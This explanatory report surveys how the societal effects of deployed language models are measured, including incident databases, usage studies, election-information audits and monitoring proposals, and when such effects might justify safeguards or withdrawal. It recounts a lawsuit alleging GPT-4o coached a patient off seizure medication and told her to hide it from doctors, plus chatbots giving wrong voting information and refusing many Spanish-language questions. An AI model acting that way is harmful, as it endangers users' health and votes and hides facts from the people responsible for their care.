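# Societal impacts of deployed language models and when they justify safeguards or withdrawal

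## Why evidence about a model's effects could lead to its withdrawal

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, write prose and code, and increasingly carry out tasks for users. Most people use one as a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, or as part of another company's product. By early 2026 almost a billion people used general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. At that scale, a model can have effects well beyond any one conversation, such as changing what voters believe about a candidate or whether a firm still hires junior copywriters. If the effects are bad enough, a developer or regulator might have reason to change the model, limit its use or withdraw it.

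### Three kinds of information

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) suggested, in one sentence of *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, that findings about a model's impacts could inform a company's or regulator's decision to add safeguards, or even to recall a model already in use. They saw governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, as partly a problem of information, as with aircraft and medicines, because a society can hardly keep a product safe without reliable facts about it. They identified three kinds of facts. Capabilities are the tasks a model can perform, which affect what it is suited to and how it could be misused. Controllability is whether the model reliably acts as its users or developers intend, which affects how likely it is to cause harm by accident. Impacts are the effects the model might have on the world, such as worsening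 disinformation or displacing workers.

The paper says that evidence about a model's effects could lead to its withdrawal, but not how bad an effect would have to be or how anyone would show that a particular model had caused it. Most of the paper concerns the conditions under which outsiders can scrutinise a model properly.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had on general release by July 2026, illustrates these distinctions. On capabilities, Anthropic announced that the underlying model, with only high-level human input, had trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being a hundredth of the size. On controllability, Anthropic reported in the same announcement that an automated assessment had found a low level of deception, cooperation with users' misuse and similar behaviour. Anthropic later rated Fable 5's alignment risk, roughly the danger that a model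 acts against its developer's intentions, as "very low" in a system card (the document in which a developer publishes its test results). Anthropic was assessing its own product in each case, which is one reason Anderljung and colleagues wanted outsiders to check such claims.

Even if the verdicts are right, they don't show whether people who ask Fable 5 about an election come away better informed, or whether the firms that pay for it hire fewer graduates. High capability and good control can even increase a model's impact. A model that does a copywriter's work well and exactly as the client asks is a greater threat to the copywriter's job than one that keeps making mistakes.

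Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, instead divide evaluation into three layers. The first covers the model by itself, the second covers what happens when people use it, and the third and widest covers society, institutions and the economy. Capabilities and much of controllability belong to the first layer, while "impact" is split between the other two. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarizes the scheme and states that tests of the model alone give early signs of possible harm but are not sufficient evidence that harm occurs.

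### Why testing before release cannot settle impacts

A model's impact is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Researchers can only estimate the second, which is called the counterfactual. Before release, they cannot observe the first either, because the public is not using the model yet.

Testers therefore have to guess who the users will be and what they will want. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) pointed out that safety tests spanning several turns of conversation were scarce, and that the existing ones mostly assumed a user with bad intentions. Such tests don't cover an ordinary person talking through a worry over an evening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study that trained models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points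 more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. According to the Report, this implies that some harms surface only in deployment. A narrower reading is that these benchmarks were the wrong tests and that a better one might have detected the problem.

A small trial can also miss a harm that affects many people once a model is widely used. If a model leaves one user in a thousand with a false belief they would not otherwise hold, a trial with 500 volunteers would more likely than not include no such person. Among 100 million users, about 100,000 would be affected.

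*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for dealing with models that turn out to be dangerous after release, gives several reasons why assessments made before release miss some risks. Some risks arise only when a model interacts with other systems, organisations and hostile users. Others take time to develop, such as the vulnerability that follows job losses in critical industries. A model can also gain abilities after release, as outsiders connect it to new tools. In one hypothetical scenario from the paper, a company raises the number of requests a customer may send each hour and changes nothing else. Software agents built on the model, which used to stall a few minutes into every hour, become practical. Start-ups sell them to mainstream customers, and journalists then discover that opposition forces have been using them to destabilise a small country's government.

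People and institutions also adapt in helpful ways. Readers may grow warier of what they see online, and workers may move into jobs that the model complements. Testing a model cannot predict whether the helpful adaptations will outweigh the harmful ones, because that depends on decisions people have not yet made. A longer testing period would help only a little with the slow effects. Anderljung and colleagues noted that GPT-4 was evaluated for six months before its release. That is a long time for a software test, but labour markets take longer to adjust.

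### Safeguards, restrictions, withdrawal and recall

Safeguards such as output filters, acceptable-use rules and changes in training reduce a model's harm while keeping the model available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor to Fable 5 describes one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. The form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can be used for defence or attack.

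A restriction limits who may use a model, how much, or for what. For example, in September 2026 Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public and limited who could use it, as AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Withdrawal means ceasing to offer a model to new and existing users. Recall goes further, because the developer disables or takes back a model that people already use. Laws that use the word "recall" define it in their own ways. For a chatbot on a company's website, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same, since people lose the model as soon as the company stops offering it. O'Brien and colleagues list steps beyond removing a model from the market, including cutting power to the computers that run it and destroying the model. They also count "severe social or economic effects" among the reasons a company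 might want to shut a model down, so more than one paper suggests that impacts could justify withdrawal.

Whether a developer can recall a model depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls. Users reach it over the internet, so the developer can filter requests and replies, slow them down or refuse to answer. If the developer stops answering requests, every user loses the model at once. An open-weight model's weights, the numbers it uses to turn a request into a reply, are in files that anyone can download and run on their own machine. Users' requests to these copies don't go through the developer, so the developer can't shut them off.

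A developer can withdraw an open-weight model only in a weak sense, by taking down the download page. Hosting sites like GitHub and Hugging Face can also remove the files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges a significant barrier to casual misusers. Removal does little to stop a determined person, who can keep a saved copy or find one posted elsewhere. A developer can fix a fault in a hosted model for everyone, but with an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, adds that the original developer cannot in practice decommission the systems that other people build from released weights.

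A developer that hosts a model can later lose control of it. Stability AI initially offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, as Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to consider the likely effects beforehand. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI, fearing fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, released the smallest of four sizes of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and the largest nine months later. The paper reports minimal evidence of misuse in the meantime, but cautions that the activities of states and other skilled groups are hard to observe. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because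 of safety concerns, according to the CBS News report *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model can draw on what has happened to the people using it, rather than relying on a forecast as it must when deciding whether to release one.

### Acute and diffuse harm

Some harms to users are acute, meaning that they occur as a particular event with a date and a victim. In October 2026, for example, the parents of a patient with epilepsy sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for their daughter to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors, and that she then died, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). Evidence would have to show whether the advice caused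 her death, but a court can examine the whole claim because it concerns one person, one named model and a specific piece of advice.

A diffuse harm spreads over many people in amounts too small or indirect to appear as separate incidents. Suppose that firms would have hired 10,000 junior copywriters this year but hire 9,900 because of a certain model. A hundred people miss out on jobs they would have had, but none of them can prove it, because any rejected applicant might have been rejected anyway, and most employers could not say which vacancy they would otherwise have filled. The loss is as real as if a hundred named people had been dismissed, but it can be detected only by comparing the number hired with an estimate of how many would have been hired without the model.

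Disinformation covers much of the range between these cases. When a propaganda operation uses a particular company's model, investigators may find fake accounts, a perpetrator and perhaps records on the developer's servers. A gradual drift in the beliefs of millions of users, caused by slightly mistaken or slanted answers, leaves no such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI-written content could change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that real-world use of AI for manipulation, though documented, was not yet widespread. One possible explanation is that some of the effect is diffuse or has yet to occur, so it does not show up as incidents.

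Job loss is one of the more diffuse effects. Layoffs are visible, but an employer may have several reasons for them and may use several models. A vacancy that a firm never advertises leaves no trace. The same Report found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. (Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is being used for.) Such a pattern appears in employment statistics long before anyone could write an incident report about it.

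The distinction between acute and diffuse harms matters because developers face more pressure over acute ones. A bereaved family can sue, but a copywriter who never got an interview has nobody to sue. The Report makes the general point that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Diffuse harms are also harder to repair. A developer can try to train or filter away dangerous medical advice, but if a chatbot displaces writers because it writes well, there is no faulty output to filter. The remaining options are to limit its use, withdraw it or help the writers by other means. Drastic remedies such as withdrawal therefore come into question sooner for diffuse harms, even though the evidence for those harms is weaker.

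### From a suspected effect to a decision

O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting a model down can break the applications that other companies have built on it, which in certain industries could lead to deaths or serious economic harm. A suspicion that a model is harmful is therefore not enough to act on, and the steps from suspicion to decision have a natural order.

Somebody must first detect a possible effect, perhaps through a cluster of complaints or an unexpected dip in hiring, and then measure it against an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Researchers also have to work out how much of the effect is due to this model rather than to its rivals, older software or an ordinary recession, because an effect of AI in general doesn't justify withdrawing one company's product. A developer or regulator must next judge whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. The *International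 AI Safety Report 2026* calls the problem of when to act an "evidence dilemma", because acting early risks a useless or harmful measure, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. Whoever decides to act must choose among safeguards, restrictions and withdrawal, and then check whether the harm went down. Withdrawal may not reduce it, because users can switch to another model (known as substitution), and the replacement may have the same effect on beliefs or hiring.

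## Finding out what effects a deployed model is having

Evidence of most effects of a deployed model is scattered among organisations that rarely share it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts this evidence into three kinds. Integration data cover which products contain a model and which industries have adopted it. Usage data cover what people do with those products. Impact and incident data cover what happens to people and institutions afterwards, and come from reports of particular failures, surveys, and statistics on, for example, income and employment. The paper recommends that governments link all three. For instance, a fall in hiring is weak evidence that a chatbot reduced employment until someone can show that the firms hiring less were the ones using it.

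### Where a model is in use

The company that runs a model on its servers, known as the host, usually has the best integration data. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT. Mistral Large was built by Mistral, but Microsoft hosts it and other firms build applications on it, so each company has part of the data. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask hosts how many requests a model handles, broken down by industry and region. Economists could compare the regional figures with local wages or unemployment. A regulator could see whether many employers were screening CVs with the same model, in which case its bias would affect the same applicant at each firm.

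Hosts have a commercial reason not to share integration data, because competitors could use it to find unserved customers. Surveys are a partial substitute, and the US Census Bureau already asks businesses about their use of AI. But even complete integration data would not measure harm. If a law firm sends a million requests a month, that count doesn't show whether the firm is hiring fewer trainees or taking on cases it used to turn away.

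The use of open-weight models is harder to track. Many people use them through a cloud company, which can count requests, but when someone runs a copy on a private machine, no one else has a record of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review requested by the state's governor, proposes that the sites distributing or hosting models periodically publish download and query figures, since the developer of an open-weight model may have little idea where it went. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one copy might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, but publishing the figures would improve on current practice. The review cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Developers averaged 15% on downstream impact, their lowest score in any area.

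### Summarising conversations that nobody reads

Chat logs are the most detailed evidence of what people do with a chatbot. They also contain medical histories, family quarrels and company secrets. Some developers have therefore built systems in which a language model reads the conversations and researchers see only totals and summaries.

Anthropic's system is called Clio, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from chat summaries, describes its stages. Suppose a user gives Claude a CV with their name and address and asks for a cover letter for a paralegal job in Leeds. A language model, instructed to leave out personal details, writes a short description of what the user wanted, such as "asked for help with a job application". Clio then groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards any cluster with too few chats (fewer than 50, say) or too few users. A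 model writes a summary of each remaining cluster. Finally, a model audits each summary for privacy, grading it from 1 (contains names, locations or other direct identifiers) to 5 (contains only general details). The full system also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy to make them easier to browse.

*Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, acknowledges that personal details might survive several stages, especially if the stages fail together. That seems a real possibility, because language models do both the redacting and the auditing, and if one model doesn't recognise a detail as identifying, the next may not either. A summary could also expose a small community without naming any of its members.

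Discarding small clusters protects privacy but can hide misuse by a few users from researchers. If one operator uses a handful of accounts to write thousands of fake local news stories, the cluster may have too few users to be kept. Clio's summaries are better suited to studying common uses than rare and dangerous ones, and developers report on influence operations separately.

For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude across the economy, Anthropic asks Claude a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) used the answers to describe conversations from November 2025 on five dimensions: the skills of user and model, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy Claude had, whether Claude succeeded (by its own assessment), and whether the purpose was personal, educational or work. The transcripts came from Claude.ai,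 which Anthropic (2026) uses as its source on consumer use, and from the company's own programming interface, which mostly serves businesses. They exclude firms that buy Claude through another company's cloud. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a single week in February, the same week it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. A difference from November could therefore reflect the new model, an unusual week or a real change in what people want.

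In *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's researchers (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages into preset categories instead of letting clusters emerge from the data. In an automated pipeline, a language model labelled messages from a representative sample of conversations by topic, whether they concerned work, the user's intention and how satisfied the user seemed. The sample held about 1.1 million conversations, and no member of the team saw the content of a message, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School. Fixed labels make it easier to follow a trend, but a use nobody anticipated ends up under "other" or in the wrong category.

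United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* lists what the study leaves out: business and education accounts, people under 18, and anyone not logged in. These omissions matter a good deal for social effects, because the sample excludes people such as employees using ChatGPT through their firm's account and fifteen-year-olds who confide in it. The automated labels can also be wrong, particularly for nuanced or multilingual conversations.

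### From counts of use to estimates of harm

If a developer reported that people had written two million cover letters with its chatbot in a month, the number would not show whether the applicants got better jobs, whether recruiters had stopped reading cover letters, or whether the applicants would have written much the same thing unaided. The chatbot's logs may also omit people who lose out without using it, such as a copywriter whose client has switched to it.

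Usage figures can still help estimate harm when combined with information about what went wrong. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried this for conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to estimate the number in which a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them, and to find out whether that number was rising faster than use.

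To estimate how many conversations about suicide chatbots handled badly, researchers started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that rate to weekly American users of all chatbots, whose number they estimated rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Summed over each year, this gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's grades of its own models' replies, they inferred that about 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, about 20% in the next two months, and about 8% from October. The estimated number of bad conversations therefore rose by two-thirds, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while their share fell from 60% to about a third.

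Mengesha and colleagues label this pattern "mitigating" because more people are using the product but each use is less harmful. When they allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, that label was 58.6% likely. The calculation is useful mainly because it distinguishes wider use from a more dangerous product, which a rising total alone cannot do. Its inputs are less certain than the percentages suggest. OpenAI's 0.15% is one company's figure from one date, so the apparent tripling of these conversations comes entirely from growth in users. OpenAI graded its models on "challenging" conversations, and the share of bad replies in ordinary ones may have been lower. A bad reply also may not injure anyone, and the estimate doesn't subtract the harm that chatbots may have prevented.

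### How incident databases collect cases

Incident databases start from events in which something visibly went wrong. Two of the best known are the Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two define an incident differently.

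The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to harm on a fixed list. The list covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of labour and intellectual property law, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD classes events that could plausibly have led to such harm as hazards. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a pharmacist catches the mistake, the event can qualify as an incident for the AI Incident Database but should be only a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

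Their collection methods differ even more. Volunteers send reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to do with them. By Mengesha and colleagues' count, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so its coverage depends heavily on what a small group happens to read. The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to classify them. Each cluster covers a four-day window, so a follow-up story published a week later can become a second incident. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards.

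The self-harm study shows that such totals can mean little. A search of the OECD monitor for American cases produced eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the team removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the number of matching entries rose from two to twelve, but a language model's estimate of the harms described in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of that increase, and one of them was based on a statistic OpenAI had published about users with signs of suicidal thoughts.

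News coverage also misses a great deal. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a case must pass through to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and pass the record to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If each stage let through half the cases that reached it, fewer than 2% would enter the database. The cases that get through tend to be sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims who have the means to complain.

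### Why a slow fall in hiring never registers

Suppose 2,000 accountancy firms each took on five trainees a year, and a new model leads each to take on four. Each year, 2,000 people miss a start in the profession but, like the junior copywriters, cannot prove it. At any one firm, a drop from five to four looks like normal variation. The firm dismisses nobody, so there is no date on which the harm occurred.

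A journalist might write about the trend once economists had published figures. The OECD's software could then record the article as one incident, though declining to hire someone breaches no labour right and the case for counting it as "harm to communities" is weak. Editors at the AI Incident Database look for discrete events and would probably leave it out. The loss of 2,000 posts a year would therefore produce one entry or none, while a chatbot that swore at a single customer could produce one if the exchange went viral.

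Better reporting would not fix this, because nobody in the example has an event to report. Mengesha and colleagues accept that researchers need population surveys and company data instead to study such diffuse harms. Sidhu and colleagues say that counting the harm one model spreads across many people is an open problem, and that the companies that provide and deploy the system cannot see some diffuse effects.

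### Proposals for reporting adverse events

Outsiders discover most of the failures that become public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 cases from the AI Incident Database between 2020 and 2026. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. In 77.1% of cases, the study found no evidence of the ongoing monitoring that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

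Both figures probably make companies look worse than they are. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that faults a company finds and fixes quietly rarely reach a public database. They also looked for evidence of monitoring by searching the incident reports for keywords, so they would have missed any monitoring that reporters didn't mention. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This makes automated detection look better, though many faults in a cloud service never harm the public. Mumtaz and colleagues excluded misinformation and deliberate misuse, so their study has little bearing on disinformation.

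Bommasani and colleagues propose that the government collect reports directly, as it does for aircraft incidents and reactions to vaccines. Developers would have to report specified adverse events, and users could report them voluntarily. Officials would pass each report to the agency with authority over the matter, and could share anonymised findings with other developers. One advantage is that the government need not predict every kind of harm. Reporting also places a fairly small burden on companies, which have to act only when an adverse event occurs.

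Compliance with reporting rules is the obvious weak point, since doctors and others often fail to report vaccine reactions even when required to. Confidentiality can help. NASA, for example, collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents for the US aviation regulator.

It is harder to settle how broad the reporting rules should be. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have overwhelmed officials with trivial reports. Sidhu and colleagues discuss others who want companies to report every incident and near miss, because events that seem insignificant separately may be severe in aggregate. The broader rule has some appeal for disinformation, since a thousand complaints about the same false claim could reveal a pattern. Neither rule would reveal the missing trainees. Existing legal duties are narrower than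 either proposal.

### What developers publish about social impact

Developers could fill some of these gaps themselves. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) checked how far they do by reading 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 183 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders, and by interviewing developers. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of the people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the results.

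Developers' reports averaged 0.72, against 2.62 for outside evaluations. Part of that gap probably arises because the team searched for outside papers that evaluated these subjects, but scored developers' release reports whether or not they contained such an evaluation. This difference in selection less easily explains changes between older and newer reports from the same company. Meta's reports scored 3 on bias for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only 1 for Llama 4. Reporting of environmental costs fell across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. One developer told the interviewers that companies run evaluations if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

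Outsiders can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't find out how many people labelled its training data or what they earned. Only 12% of developers' reports covered this labour, and outside evaluations barely addressed it. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on deployment, such as changes in public trust, inequality and employment. A developer could therefore score full marks on all seven subjects without reporting whether its model displaced workers.

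### Six conditions for outside scrutiny

Anderljung and colleagues argue that outsiders can properly check a developer's claims only under six conditions, abbreviated as ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise. Many of their examples concern dangerous capabilities, so researchers who study elections or jobs need to adapt the conditions somewhat.

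The access that Anderljung and colleagues describe includes querying a model many times, retraining it, inspecting its internal workings and using a version without safety training. A labour economist has little need for most of that. Older versions of the model and data that the developer doesn't hold, which are also on their list, matter more. Someone investigating last year's election needs the model that voters used, but developers often make it unavailable. Social networks have the posts that people saw, and employers have the payroll records. Researchers therefore need more than the AI developer's cooperation, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving agreements with social media companies.

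A searching attitude means looking for problems that nobody has listed yet. A fixed test can miss these problems, and a company can learn to pass it. Volkswagen, for example, designed cars to meet emissions limits only during the regulator's tests. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot gives the right polling date might find no errors and still overlook that its users have stopped reading local news. Researchers also need legal protection to explore freely. Bommasani and colleagues report that companies' terms of service often forbid research into a model's safety and trustworthiness, so researchers risk being banned or even sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith.

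Proportionality means more scrutiny where the risk is greater. One criterion is how many people a model affects, so a chatbot of ordinary ability with hundreds of millions of users could deserve closer study of its effect on public opinion than a far more capable model used in a few laboratories.

Research on a model's effects is independent only if the developer gives up control over who does it, who pays them, what they ask and how, what access they get, and what happens to the results. OpenAI's usage study doesn't meet that standard, since six of its seven authors list an affiliation with the company. Its figures may well be right, and no outsider could have produced them without OpenAI's data. But readers can't know which questions the company would not have allowed.

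Researchers need money, computing power and time. Anderljung and colleagues recommend at least six months of outside scrutiny before a frontier model's release. Someone studying slow social effects needs less computing power but has to start early, with a record of hiring or public opinion from before the release. A careful study of one model could easily take longer than the time before its successor appears. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after Opus 4.5, while a single graduate recruitment cycle takes a year.

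Studying a deployed model's effects takes expertise from more than one discipline. A political scientist might mistake a change in a chatbot's filters for a change in what its users wanted to know, and an engineer might think the chatbot caused a swing in opinion that happens before every election. A team that reads only English would also miss what the model tells users in other languages.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

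Access in 2026 only partly meets these conditions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers who share confidential material usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

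Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits with four levels of assurance. The lowest matches current best practice. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors would be able to rule out serious deception by the company. The audits would cover "emergent social phenomena", but the examples given are addiction to AI and help with self-harm, so an auditor could follow the proposal without examining effects on employment.

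A researcher without a contract can still test public models, survey users, analyse published summaries and ask volunteers to donate their conversations. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, shows that donation can work, although people who share their chats may not resemble those who keep them private. Data linking what particular people did with a model to what happened to them afterwards are the hardest to obtain. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) went some way towards this by linking users' survey answers to their use of Claude through the company's privacy-preserving system. An outside economist would need Anthropic's agreement to link the same records to wages or job losses.

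## Measuring effects on disinformation and political opinion

People use the phrase "AI disinformation" for three things that need different remedies. Strictly, disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive, such as a forged government letter that a foreign operative drafts with a chatbot. A chatbot can also mislead voters by mistake, for example by giving the wrong registration deadline. The third thing people mean is lawful persuasion, such as a campaign openly using a chatbot to argue for its candidate. A developer can ban the operative and correct the deadline, but the campaign may have broken no rule, even if its chatbot changes more minds than the forged letter.

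Real cases can fall on both sides of these distinctions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion by people who hide who they are or what they want, so an operation can qualify even if everything it publishes is true. A candidate's advertisement can name its sponsor and still show an event that never happened. No US federal law governs the use of AI in elections, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), so the legality of such an advertisement depends largely on the state.

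This material can affect an election only if a model produces it, it reaches people, it changes some of those people's beliefs, and the new beliefs change what they do. Researchers have good measurements of what models produce and, in experiments, of how much that material changes beliefs. They know much less about how many people it reaches, and very little about how it affects votes.

### What chatbots produce on request

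Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against false claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports. They did worse with pictures and recordings. Most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves, so a voter who asks a chatbot whether a photograph is real may get false reassurance. Follow-up tests in October found that models would still make fake election images. (The requests in the study included a picture of a dumpster full of ballots.)

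Tests like these measure whether a model will produce such an image, but not how many people ask for one or see it. Advertising figures are a closer measure of reach, because campaigns pay for viewers. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million by October 2026, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project considers this an underestimate because AI is hard to detect. But the total includes any advertisement found to have used AI, whether or not it was deceptive, so it doesn't measure deception.

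### Wrong answers about voting

The largest audit of chatbots before the 2026 midterms measured the chatbots' own errors. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the audit, which covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. To match what voters were looking up, researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and applied them to 63 close races. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. A smaller share, 5.9%, could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day.

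Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), says Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit that ran the test replied that the ordinary website gave comparable results. The objection is fair to raise against any audit, since voters use the model with its usual safeguards, but the website results seem to address it here.

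Other audits give very different figures:

- Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that most answers about the time, place and manner of voting, and about who could vote, were accurate 92 to 95% of the time, according to Bode and Groome.
- A study covered by Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated.
- *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county. They failed to say which congressional district the address was in 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, as Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, describe.
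- NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

Much of the disagreement between audits comes from differences in their tests. Listing every race on the ballot at an address is harder than saying when the polls close. Some audits count an incomplete answer as a failure and others do not, and NewsGuard bases its prompts on falsehoods already in circulation. Researchers can therefore use an audit to compare chatbots that faced the same questions, but none of these rates is the chance that AI in general misinforms a voter.

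An average can also hide a group that chatbots serve badly. In the seven-chatbot test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Greene also found lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Refusing to answer is safer than inventing a deadline, but only if the voter learns where to find the answer. The States United Democracy Center (2026) found that AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website in less than half of nearly 1,000 responses from late 2025 and early 2026. Developers could correct this with a fairly simple safeguard.

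Audits are especially useful as evidence for action because they identify both the model and the mistake. Errors alone can be enough to end a model's public release, as they were for Meta's science model Galactica in 2022. But none of the election audits measured, for comparison, how often an ordinary search page, a campaign leaflet or a neighbour would have misled the same voters.

They also don't show how many voters saw the answers, and surveys give different figures. A Pew Research Center survey found that 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, according to Bode and Groome. In a National Conference on Citizenship survey cited by Schaul and Duncan, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. Both results can be right, because Pew asked about chatbots and one election, while AI summaries now appear above ordinary search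 results without users asking for them.

As an illustration, if 8% of a million adults each asked a chatbot one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, about 4,700 people would receive such an answer. Some would check it, and others would already have registered or not be planning to vote. The number who lost their vote would therefore be smaller, perhaps much smaller, but no audit has measured it.

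### How far influence operations reach

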